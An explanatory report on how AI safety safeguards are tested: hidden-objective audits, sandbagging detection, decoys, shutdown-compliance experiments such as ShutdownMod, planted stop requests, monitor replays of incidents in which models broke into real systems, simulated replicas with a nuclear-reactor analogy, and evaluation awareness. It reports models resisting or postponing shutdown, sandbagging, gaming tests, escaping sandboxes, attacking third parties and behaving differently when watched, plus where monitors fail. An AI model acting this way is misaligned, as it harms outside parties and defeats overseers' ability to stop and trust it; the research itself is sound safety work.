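
In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a harmless hidden objective. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. The researchers invented 52 flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the language model to exploit them while hiding that it did so. Four teams then had three days to investigate the model, and three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, while the others could also study its internal workings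 and training data.

That test involved only one model and four teams, so the result is closer to a demonstration than to a detection rate. Later work used AI agents as auditors, which makes audits easier to repeat. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic reported that an agent found the same model's hidden objective in 13% of its attempts. Combining findings from many attempts raised this to 42%.

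Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, *AuditBench*, with 56 models. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country, and is trained not to admit it. An auditing agent did best with tools that sent the model many varied prompts. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the agent, so testing the tools alone would have been misleading.

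Models were also much easier to audit when they had learned the planted behaviour from invented documents than when they had learned it from examples of the behaviour. The assumption of equal detectability matters here too, because a flaw that arises by accident in ordinary training may be easier or harder to find than either kind of planted flaw, and testing planted flaws cannot show which.

A set that contains only flawed models also can't show how often auditors accuse a sound one. The UK AI Security Institute included sound models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team trained some of five models to deliberately do badly on tests, and another team could not reliably identify them. The most promising detection method was a little extra training, which restored the hidden abilities. However, it sometimes improved the sound models too, which raised false suspicions.

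Researchers test control protocols by telling a model to misbehave and using it in place of one that nobody can trust. The validity of the test depends on how closely the two models resemble each other.

### Decoys as tripwires

A decoy is a planted object that nobody should use, such as a password that opens nothing. Unlike a stand-in, which tests a safeguard, a decoy is itself a safeguard because it raises an alarm when someone uses it. In 1987 the astronomer Clifford Stoll was tracking an intruder in the computers of a Californian laboratory and planted invented military files there. The intruder stayed connected to read them long enough for telephone engineers to trace the call to Hanover.

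Decoys cause few false alarms because nobody has a legitimate reason to use them. With AI agents, this depends on what triggers the alarm. An agent asked to tidy a folder may open every file in it, including the decoy, without meaning any harm. An attempt to log in with a decoy password is much stronger evidence of harmful intent.

An untouched decoy password is weak evidence of good behaviour, because an agent that would misuse passwords may never have come across it or may have suspected a test. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent would misuse passwords, and that such an agent would take the decoy 30% of the time. If the decoy stays untouched, the estimated chance of misuse falls only to about 7%. The company also has to test the decoy itself, by having an employee use the false password and checking that someone responds to the alarm.

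### How far outside reviewers trust the evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses evidence of this kind as part of its argument that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it does not know about. Misalignment here means goals or behaviour that conflict with what the developer intended. Four supporting claims draw on earlier models, "adversarially-designed training processes", the training of the current models and an alignment assessment. Each claim on its own supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can make a strong case, but less so if they share a weakness. One possible weakness, listed among the report's limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

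METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. In its review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6 (summarised in METR, 2026), it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. Its main disagreement was about how likely the alignment assessment was to detect a problem. The assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour, and METR suspected it had missed more. METR also said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

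The next review was more critical. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited abilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

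This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that the company removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

In both reviews, METR's agreement rested partly on facts outside the tests, namely weeks of public use in the first and limited abilities in the second. Neither will necessarily hold for a more capable model. Ajeya Cotra (2026) also writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game developers' alignment tests. Antivirus companies once improved their scores similarly by adding harmless simulated viruses to their lists. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected the risk if it had been higher.

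## Replaying recorded AI activity to test shutdown and monitoring

If AI models behave differently when they recognise a test, one remedy is to build tests from real work. Replays do this by using recorded activity without carrying out the recorded actions again. A replay can test whether an agent stops on request, or whether a monitor would have noticed an agent doing harm. Earlier experiments on shutdown used an invented task, and researchers disagree about what the results mean.

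### Shutdown in an invented task

Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave thirteen leading models mathematics problems, and the models had to run a command to get each one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would run a script that shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

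Telling the models to comply with a shutdown cut the rate of shutdown resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the instruction covered shutdowns that interrupted its task, and 2% when the instruction took priority over all others. But Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter instructions raised Grok 4's resistance from 93% to 97%. The two sets of figures probably come from different versions of the test, since Palisade also varied where the instruction appeared.

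Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* built a similar task and ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its scoring was stricter than Palisade's, because a run counted as compliant only if the model ran the shutdown command immediately. Even a quick look at the script first counted as a failure.

| Instructions to the model | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance notice of a shutdown | 7% |
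| A shutdown message may come, and you must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority, and you comply by running the command | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will wipe and replace you | 100% |
| Solve the problems; the shutdown request comes only afterwards | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions. The rule of three puts Gemini's failure rate in each of these versions below 0.3%, but only for this task and wording.

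Google DeepMind concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance to shutdown better than a drive to survive. Palisade's researchers also attribute it mostly to a drive to finish the task, so the two groups still disagree mainly about how much clear instructions can achieve. Palisade's clarified instructions had not eliminated the resistance, and they worked less well than Google DeepMind's in Google DeepMind's version of the task. A critic commenting on the post argues that the real concern is the reasoning behind the resistance, because an agent that avoids shutdown to finish one task could apply the same logic to many others, and developers can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut.

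Either way, a few words changed the compliance rate from 84% to 100%, so a rate measured with one wording is a poor guide to the rate with another. The task was also visibly artificial. In 89% of the runs where Gemini had advance notice but failed to comply, its written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

### Turning a recording into a shutdown test

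*ShutdownMod*, published in October 2026, replaces the invented task with recordings of agents at work. Each test has three steps:

1. Record an agent working on a task, or take an existing recording, with its instructions, the agent's messages and the results of its commands.
2. Cut the recording at a chosen point and discard the rest.
3. Insert a stop request at the cut and ask the model under test to respond.

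The model can stop, postpone, refuse or ask for a signature check. The check lets it tell the operator's order from text planted in a file. The tester signs each request with a secret key, and the model's instructions identify the operator's key in advance. If the model asks for a check, the tester returns the result and the model responds again. If the model continues the task, the tester records its commands without running them.

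The researchers tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three sources, with six wordings of the request and ten cut points, for a total of 63,000 tests. They counted a model as failing to comply if it postponed, refused or issued task commands.

| Source of the recordings | Stopped | Did not comply | No clear decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to software | 96.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
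| Terminal-Bench 2: command-line tasks | 90.3% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| SWE-chat: real developers' sessions with coding agents | 96.7% | 1.4% | 1.9% |

The last column contains mainly empty or malformed replies, which are not refusals, but an operator who needed to stop the agent could not rely on them. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest non-compliance rate of any model, at 11.7% on Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three sources.

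Failure rates varied widely around these averages, depending on the reason a request cited and when it came. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen failed to comply with 27% of requests that cited a production outage, but only 2% of those that cited a cancelled task. Its failure rate was 22% for requests in the first tenth of a recording and 3% for those in the last tenth. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek V4 Pro's failure rate instead rose from 1.6% to 6.1%. A company that tested only one wording at one point in a recording could easily miss the conditions in which its agent fails to comply.

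The number of tests also overstates the independent evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no failures in about 3,000 SWE-chat tests, which would put its failure rate below 0.1% if the tests were independent. But the tests came from only 50 sessions. If the model always responded the same way within a session, the results would only put its failure rate below about 6%.

### Why agents carried on

Some agents carried on after confirming that the request was genuine. Among replies that did not comply, 61% on SWE-chat, 25% on SWE-bench and 11% on Terminal-Bench came after a successful signature check. In one case, the model Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its repair was "complete and unsubmitted".

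Other failures look more like misunderstandings. In 18.5% of the SWE-chat failures the researchers could classify, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing. Kimi also treated a warning about its budget as a reason to hurry, writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason models gave was that the request looked suspicious, but few of those models used the signature check.

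On SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, most agents that failed to comply issued the next task command without formally refusing or postponing. A monitor that counted only formal refusals and postponements would miss most failures. The reasons the models wrote may not be the actual causes.

### Stop requests from strangers

*ShutdownMod* also tested whether agents stop when they shouldn't. The researchers removed the signature check and hid a fake emergency stop request, supposedly from a manager, in files and query results that the agent read during its task. Stopping counted as a failure, because it meant that anyone able to edit a file could halt the agent. The table compares these results with those for genuine requests on Terminal-Bench, where any reply other than a stop counted as a failure.

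| Model | Did not stop for a genuine request, with signature checks | Did not stop for a genuine request, without checks | Stopped for a planted request, without checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26% | 48% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 6% | 29% | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6% | 23% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 29% | 7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% | 4% | 26 of 32 |
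| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 4% | 12 of 32 |

Without signature checks, the models that obeyed genuine requests most readily also tended to obey planted ones. A tester who tried only genuine requests would rank Gemini near the top and miss how easily a stranger could stop it. DeepSeek did fairly well on both measures, but 32 trials is a small sample. Even Qwen's score of zero is consistent with a true rate of up to 9%.

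Six of the seven models stopped more often when they could check the signature. The seventh, DeepSeek, stopped much less often, mainly because many of its replies contained neither a valid decision nor a task command. A more secure stop procedure can therefore be harder to use correctly. The benchmark tests with signatures contained only genuine requests, so they don't measure how often a model would reject a forged one.

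The owner of a website may want to stop someone else's agent, and a planted message may be the only way to do so. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park tested four such messages against agents with harmful tasks. They put the message in the second web page each agent visited, so the results cover only cases where the agent receives it. How well the messages worked depended heavily on the model, and all four also stopped agents doing harmless work.

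### Cut-offs that need no consent

An agent's agreement to stop does not show that anyone can force it to stop. A "stop" reply in *ShutdownMod* does not end any running process, so the test cannot show whether a cut-off works. The network cut-off should close the agent's connections whatever the agent replies. Lee and colleagues compare this kind of control to an emergency-stop button, which is part of the machine's surroundings rather than the process it halts.

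An agent's willingness to shut down still matters, because an unwilling agent may look for gaps in the cut-off or try to prevent anyone from using it. *ShutdownMod* cannot detect the second tactic, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send the shutdown request would score as fully compliant.

Anthropic and OpenAI built stronger cut-offs after their models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's system checks a model's actions as it works, blocks apparent attempts to escape or exploit the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Fortune reports that OpenAI's system pauses activity automatically if staff cannot resolve an alert within 30 minutes. But according to OpenAI's technical report, staff are expected to pause the activity themselves if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI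 is still building a way to end a test when nobody responds.

That difference could matter in an emergency. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that it did not need to stop. Two weeks later, agents in such tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

### Would the monitors have caught it?

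Replaying a recorded incident through a monitor shows whether the monitor would have raised an alarm, without repeating the harm. Anthropic did this with three of its incidents, which involved Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and an internal research model. The company reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour, but gives no detection rate.

The classifiers that screen Anthropic's public products for cyberattacks would have blocked the activity in all three records. They flagged it at the instructions, which described a hacking exercise. A company that needs to run such exercises can't rely on a classifier that blocks all of them. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, each classifier still flagged more than 40% of the turns in each record, including many before the model reached the internet.

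Anthropic also tried two other monitors. "Auto mode", in its coding tool, checks each proposed action and denies dangerous ones, but lets the agent try something else. An offline monitor reads the record afterwards, including the model's written reasoning. Anthropic designed the offline monitor to catch sabotage and unusually reckless actions like these, but did not design auto mode for this kind of failure.

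| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode: actions denied | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor, with the written reasoning | About 1% of actions flagged; probable miss | About 50% flagged during the attack | Caught |
| Offline monitor, without the reasoning | About 50% flagged | No figure given | Nothing flagged |

Anthropic judges that auto mode would have stopped the harm in the first two cases. After three denials in a row, auto mode prompts the user to decide whether to continue. If denials fell at random, any three consecutive actions would trigger this prompt 29% of the time in the Mythos 5 record but only 0.03% in the internal model's record. Real denials probably cluster, but the gap is large enough to explain why auto mode would do so much worse in the third case.

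The offline monitor is itself a language model, and it probably missed the Mythos 5 incident, the most serious of the three, because it accepted Mythos 5's repeated descriptions of the real internet as a simulation. Removing the reasoning fixed this, but it would have made the monitor miss the internal model's incident, which it caught only because that model had described the harm it was doing. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught all three incidents but produced two sets of false alarms.

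OpenAI makes a stronger claim about its own incident, saying that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI doesn't describe the test or give a false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't judge how well the monitor would do on another incident. Someone would also have had to act on the alert, which did not happen on 27 June. In preliminary replays, OpenAI's automatic reviewer for its coding tool would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested.

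### Giving other models the same decision

Anthropic also cut the records just before a harmful step and let other models choose the next action, a method it calls resampling. It cut them where Mythos 5 committed to uploading a malicious software package, where the internal model began to engage neighbouring systems, and where Opus 4.7 first found the real company it later attacked. The table shows the approximate share of attempts in which each model did not proceed.

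| Model making the next decision | Mythos 5 record | Internal model record | Opus 4.7 record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that produced the record | 23% | Near 0% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | Near 0% | Just under 50% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 82% |

The newer models mostly did better, but the result can depend a lot on the situation. Opus 5 turned back every time in one record and almost never in another.

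Resampling can also show whether a good outcome was typical. The internal model had eventually recognised that it was attacking a real company and stopped. When Anthropic repeated that moment and allowed up to ten more actions, the model backed off in only 5.5% of attempts. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would need about 120 actions to reach a 50% chance. Anthropic points out that the chances may not be independent, in which case the model might have continued indefinitely.

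Changing the record before the point where it is cut off helps identify what would have stopped the model. Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real near the point where Mythos 5 settled on its plan. The share of replies acknowledging that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model acted outside its sandbox just as often as before. After an explicit statement that a server was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of attempts it looked for a simulated route instead.

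A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of attempts when it came immediately before the next action, but in 40% when it came three turns earlier. A stop request that works as the latest message, as in *ShutdownMod*, may therefore work less well as a standing instruction given at the start of a long task.

The internal model's exercise was impossible because its original target had shut down. When Anthropic tried a simpler change, telling the model it could end a broken task without penalty, the model ended the task within four turns every time. Developers could easily add this option to their tests, although the result comes from a single record.

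### How far to trust a replay

A developer who builds a monitor after an incident already knows what to look for, so catching that incident in a replay is weak evidence that the monitor would catch the next one. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitor's designers had not studied. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August 2026, after disclosing the first three, and could use it for this test if the designers had not already taken it into account. The developer also has to replay ordinary work to count false alarms.

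Old records can also reveal incidents that nobody noticed. Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. But a search that misses about half of all such incidents could still have found all four, and an earlier, narrower search had missed one of them.

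Another weakness is that the agent in a recording can't react to the monitor. Auto mode would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's recorded actions, but the first denial would have changed what followed. The time of the first alarm and the harm done by then are therefore more informative than the share of actions flagged. In a small number of continuations that Anthropic ran from the point of denial, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real target, while Mythos 5 often tried similar actions and was denied again. These tests were too limited to show how often Mythos 5 would eventually have got through.

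A model repeatedly exposed to a monitor could also learn to evade it. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company modified its new classifier for use during training to avoid rewarding evasion. Replaying old records can't show whether that worked, because the models in them had never been exposed to the classifier.

Real recordings seem to make a test harder to recognise. *ShutdownMod* had two other AI models rate transcripts from 0 (real use) to 1 (a test). The developers' sessions averaged 0.43 before the stop request and 0.79 after it, close to the 0.81 that the same two models gave to a separate set of real transcripts. The two benchmarks scored above 0.9 even before the request. These ratings do not establish what the tested models themselves detected.

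A model that continues from a recording also starts with decisions it might never have made. The SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench tests in *ShutdownMod* largely avoid this by using a separate recording for each model, but SWE-chat and Anthropic's comparisons do not. The recorded actions could make a model look worse by drawing it into a plan already under way, or better because it doesn't have to make the earlier choices that lead to trouble.

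A one-turn replay is also too short to show where a new decision would lead. Opus 5 turned back every time at the chosen point in the Mythos 5 record. When Anthropic put it through a simulated exercise with similar temptations from the start, it took at least one severely harmful action in 31% of runs. The two figures are not directly comparable because the simulation was designed to provoke misbehaviour, but a tester who had seen only the replay would have expected far less harm.

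## Staged replicas, from reactor models to simulated networks

A replay can't continue past the end of its recording. To test a safeguard through a whole emergency, testers can build a replica and let the hazard occur inside it, where it harms nobody. The results apply to the original only as far as the two are alike. Nuclear engineers spent nearly twenty years finding out how far results from replicas applied to the emergency cooling of real reactors.

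### Water that missed the core

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. If a large pipe breaks in a pressurised-water reactor, most of the cooling water escapes in well under a minute, and the fuel starts to overheat. The emergency cooling system has to replace that water. In a typical design, the replacement water enters through the inlet pipes, falls through a narrow gap between the vessel wall and the core (the downcomer), and rises into the core from below. No operator would break a pipe in a power station to test this, so designers relied on calculations.

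In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers at the US Atomic Energy Commission's test station in Idaho tried the sequence in a small model called Semiscale. It had a nine-inch core with electric heaters instead of nuclear fuel. The core of a large power reactor is about 12 feet tall and 11 feet across. The engineers opened a break, let the hot water escape and injected emergency water. About 90% of the emergency water never reached the core, because steam pressure held it back and it flowed out through the break.

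The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the Commission, argued that emergency cooling might fail in a real accident too. The Commission and the manufacturers answered that the model was too small and too unlike a power reactor to show this. For example, it had one cooling loop, while most power reactors of this type have two to four. They were right about the model, but they had no larger test showing that the full-sized system would work.

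Public hearings on the question began in January 1972 and took up 125 days. The rules that followed required companies calculating the effects of such a break to treat all the emergency water injected during the bypass period as lost, regardless of who was right about scale. Companies still had to show that the metal tubes around the fuel would stay below 2,200°F (1,204°C). Assuming the bad result is true until someone has a better test is a reasonable way to use a replica of doubtful relevance.

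### Why a small model can't match everything

Part of the trouble with small models is their hot metal walls, which boil some of the incoming water and so add to the steam. In a cylinder of diameter D and height h, the wall area for each unit of water is:

πDh ÷ (πD²h/4) = 4/D

A vessel with a tenth of the diameter therefore has ten times as much hot wall for each litre of water.

Only a full-sized model of a reactor can match both its height and the amount of wall each litre of water touches. Suppose designers want a model with one sixtieth of the reactor's volume. If they shrink every dimension equally, the diameter and height both fall by a factor of 3.9, the cube root of 60. Each litre then touches 3.9 times as much wall, and the shorter column of water in the downcomer pushes less strongly towards the core. If the designers keep the full height, the diameter has to fall by a factor of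 7.7, the square root of 60, and each litre touches 7.7 times as much wall as in the reactor.

### The Loss-of-Fluid Test facility

The Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT), also in Idaho, was a compromise between these aims. It was a working 50-megawatt nuclear reactor with about a sixtieth of the volume of a large commercial one and a core 5.5 feet tall. One loop of pipes represented the three undamaged loops of a four-loop plant. A second loop had fast-opening valves to imitate the break.

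In the early 1960s, LOFT's planners intended to melt the core in a single test. By the time the reactor was ready, they wanted to study how to prevent melting. Between 1978 and 1985, its operators ran 38 tests at nuclear power, covering large and small breaks and other accidents, including a version of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

In the first large-break test with a nuclear core, in December 1978, the hottest fuel tubes reached only about 516°C. Seconds after the break, before the emergency water arrived, water already in the system flowed back through the core and cooled it. The engineers' calculations had not predicted this. A test at higher power reached about 640°C. In a 1982 test, the operators made the pumps slow down faster. The early cooling did not occur, and the fuel reached about 800°C. In all three tests, the emergency water then cooled the core.

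These results supported the view that the official calculations were cautious, though engineers argued over whether the temperature sensors on the outside of the fuel tubes had helped cool the tubes. In the last test, in July 1985, the operators held back the emergency water until part of the core had passed 1,800°C. An insulated shroud confined the worst damage to one bundle of fuel.

LOFT was itself a scale model, so it could not settle the dispute over scale. In the 1980s, engineers in Mannheim, Germany, built a full-sized vessel and downcomer without a nuclear core and injected steam to imitate what a core would produce. The steam rose mainly near the break while water poured down the far side, so much more water got through than small models had suggested. LOFT had real fuel but a small downcomer, so engineers combined the evidence from the two facilities by checking their computer programs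 against tests of several sizes.

### Staging environments

Software developers can often avoid the problem of scale, because a program is easy to copy. A staging environment is a separate copy of a live system in which developers test changes before release. For the network cut-off, it would contain the same gateway, monitor, rule and runtime, with harmless programs in place of agents. The developers could trip the cut-off there hundreds of times without interrupting anyone's work.

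The copy tends to drift from the original, starting with its data. Developers usually fill it with invented or anonymised records, which are tidier than real ones. If every test agent has a short, unaccented name, nobody will notice that the runtime rejects a stop order for an agent with an accent in its name.

Load is harder to copy. Suppose the monitor can check 1,000 connections a second. It easily keeps up with the 50 a second it receives in staging. If the live agents open 1,100 a second, the backlog grows by 100 every second, and after a minute a forbidden connection waits six seconds to be checked. A cut-off that must act within four seconds would pass in staging but fail in use.

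Configuration drifts because people change one system and forget the other. An engineer may fix an urgent problem by hand on the live gateway, or a password may expire in only one system. Eventually the cut-off may have permission to stop agents in staging but not in the live system. Developers can reduce this risk by building both systems from the same files and running a program every day to list their differences.

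A staging environment mustn't charge real bank cards or email real customers, so developers replace outside services with substitutes. This makes the environment least realistic where the live system could harm someone.

### Cyber ranges and simulated worlds

A cyber range is an isolated network that testers build for attack exercises. It might contain a fictional company's servers, staff accounts and a secret for the attacker to find. The machines run real software, so an agent that breaks into one has shown a real ability. But the range contains only what the testers have built, and a convincing imitation of the internet would be a very large project.

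Testers can avoid building the servers by having a second AI model simulate the whole environment. When the agent under test issues a command, the second model writes what the command might have printed, and the command never runs. The second model also writes the replies of any people the agent contacts. Testers can then stage an attack on a public website without using a real site or building a replica.

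Anthropic used this method to reconstruct the incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. On a simulated internet, it gave each model an exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. A run counted as severely harmful if the model took an action such as faking an identity, planting a malicious file, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. In 150 runs, Claude Mythos 5 did so 82% of the time, Claude Opus 5 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 33%. The last two figures could each be off by about seven percentage points in either direction by chance alone, so they don't show which of the newer models is safer.

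The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a similar test after an incident of its own. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, describe 100 simulated scenarios, each of which starts with a summary of failed attempts at the task. They measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone unconnected with the exercise. Four models appear in both studies:

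| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code, according to Järviniemi and colleagues | Any severely harmful act, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Mythos 5 is clearly the worst in both, but the rates for the newer models differ between the two by a factor of 30 or more. Some of the gap arises because Anthropic's definition is broader and its simulator is designed to draw out misbehaviour. These replicas are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting how often one will do harm in use.

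If no harm occurs in a replica, the replica may be unable to provoke any. Anthropic could check for this in another scenario, based on the attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face. None of Anthropic's current models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating did so in 38% of runs. The scenario could therefore provoke an attack, at least from a model trained that way.

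Anthropic's main caveat is that in every run with a severely harmful act, the model had treated at least part of the scene as fake. Mythos 5 took the whole environment for a simulation in 76% of these runs. In the other 24%, it accepted the infrastructure as real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. Anthropic points out that a model that called the scene a simulation was right, and that some clues were hard to remove, such as messages from supposed humans that read as if an AI had written them. But Mythos 5 had also called the real internet a simulation during the original incident, so a correct guess doesn't fully explain its harmful acts in the replica.

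### How testers measure evaluation awareness

Unlike steam, an AI model may behave differently because it is in a test facility. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two beliefs that could change its behaviour. One is that its surroundings are simulated, so its actions have no victims. The other is that somebody is testing its conduct. The second is evaluation awareness in the narrow sense, though researchers often use the term for both.

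The simplest way to measure whether a model can recognise a test is to ask it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. They showed each transcript to a model, asked up to five questions about whether it came from a test, and scored the transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test. They summarised the results with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The 12 models they tried had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best within that family.

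The method has biases. Questions that work well for one model can work badly for another. All the models also tended to rate transcripts written by Claude as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. Which model wrote the real-use transcripts accounted for 11% of the variation in their scores, so a careless choice of transcripts can change which model appears most aware.

A model's ability to recognise tests when asked doesn't show whether it thinks about being tested unprompted. Testers look for such thoughts in the model's written reasoning, but this gives only a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. The bound may also be getting weaker. In results published in December 2026, its latest, AISI found that models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report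 on the results, GPT-6 Astra wrote no working when it solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes.

Developers can also look in the model's internal activity for awareness that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this for Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator examines each transcript with tools that translate internal activity into words, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means these translations connect awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made.

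| Model | What the testers counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2, before release | Runs in which it considered whether it was being evaluated | 96% | 凤凰网科技 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Audit transcripts with an internal score of 6 or more | 43% | cheema |
| GPT-6 Astra | Runs in which it stated that its tools' results were made up | 89% | Järviniemi and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | 24% | Järviniemi and colleagues |
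| Claude Mythos 5 | Runs in which it raised the possibility of an alignment test | 2% | Järviniemi and colleagues |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Answers that identified an alignment test when asked | 45% | Järviniemi and colleagues |

The first figure comes from one AISI test, and a model can consider a possibility without believing it. The 43% is a stricter count from different tests, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. It suggests that awareness often affects what Mythos 5.2 does, but cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't report the direction or size of the effect.

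A test can become useless if the model often recognises that it is being tested. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. The model recognised the tests so often that Apollo doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

### Does belief change behaviour?

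To find out, experimenters can change what the model is told and keep everything else the same. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a task that offered an obvious opportunity to cheat. Telling Claude Fable 5.2 in one added line that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

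More worryingly, Fable 5.2 cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, though it hardly ever cheated in most of peralice's other planted traps. If that pattern holds more widely, good behaviour in planted traps is weak evidence of good behaviour in ordinary work.

*Value Leakage* (2026), which measures how far models' own values bias their answers, found an effect in the same direction. When the researchers told models that the prompt was part of an evaluation, the bias fell in almost all of them. This suggests that the models had not already been sure the original test was a test, since telling them so should then have changed nothing.

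A model's beliefs about being watched can also affect how it behaves. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them that a monitor was reading. In Anthropic's study of the Mythos 5 incident, the model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to follow-up questions, and in 27% when the question came as a private note.

But a model doesn't always act on what it says it believes. Järviniemi and colleagues resumed Mythos 5's task from the point where it was about to attack a stranger's software project, with a simulator in place of the internet. They put up to 16 pieces of information in its notes, suggesting or stating that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16 in its notes, Mythos 5 said when asked that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every run. When they also added a section saying not to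 attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Testers therefore have to measure how belief affects behavior separately for each model.

### Errors in both directions

A recognised replica can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. Let a be the share of runs in which the model recognises the replica, h₁ its rate of harmful acts in those runs, and h₀ its rate in the rest. The tester measures:

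a × h₁ + (1 − a) × h₀

In an invented example, one model behaves perfectly whenever it detects a test but does harm in 20% of the situations it treats as real. If it recognises 96% of tests, the tester measures a harm rate of 0.8%. A second model treats simulations as inconsequential, and does harm in 40% of the runs it recognises as simulated but in only 2% of the situations it treats as real. If it recognises 80% of the runs, the tester measures 32.4%. If neither model mistakes real use for a test, the first does ten times as much harm there as the second, even though its measured rate was about 40 times lower.

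This makes improvements hard to interpret. In AISI's scenarios, Anthropic's newer models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected an alignment test much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the drop comes from better alignment. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, but it usually said that its tools' results were fabricated, so it might attack real targets less often. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such attacks as important evidence, because models have also mistaken real environments for simulated ones.

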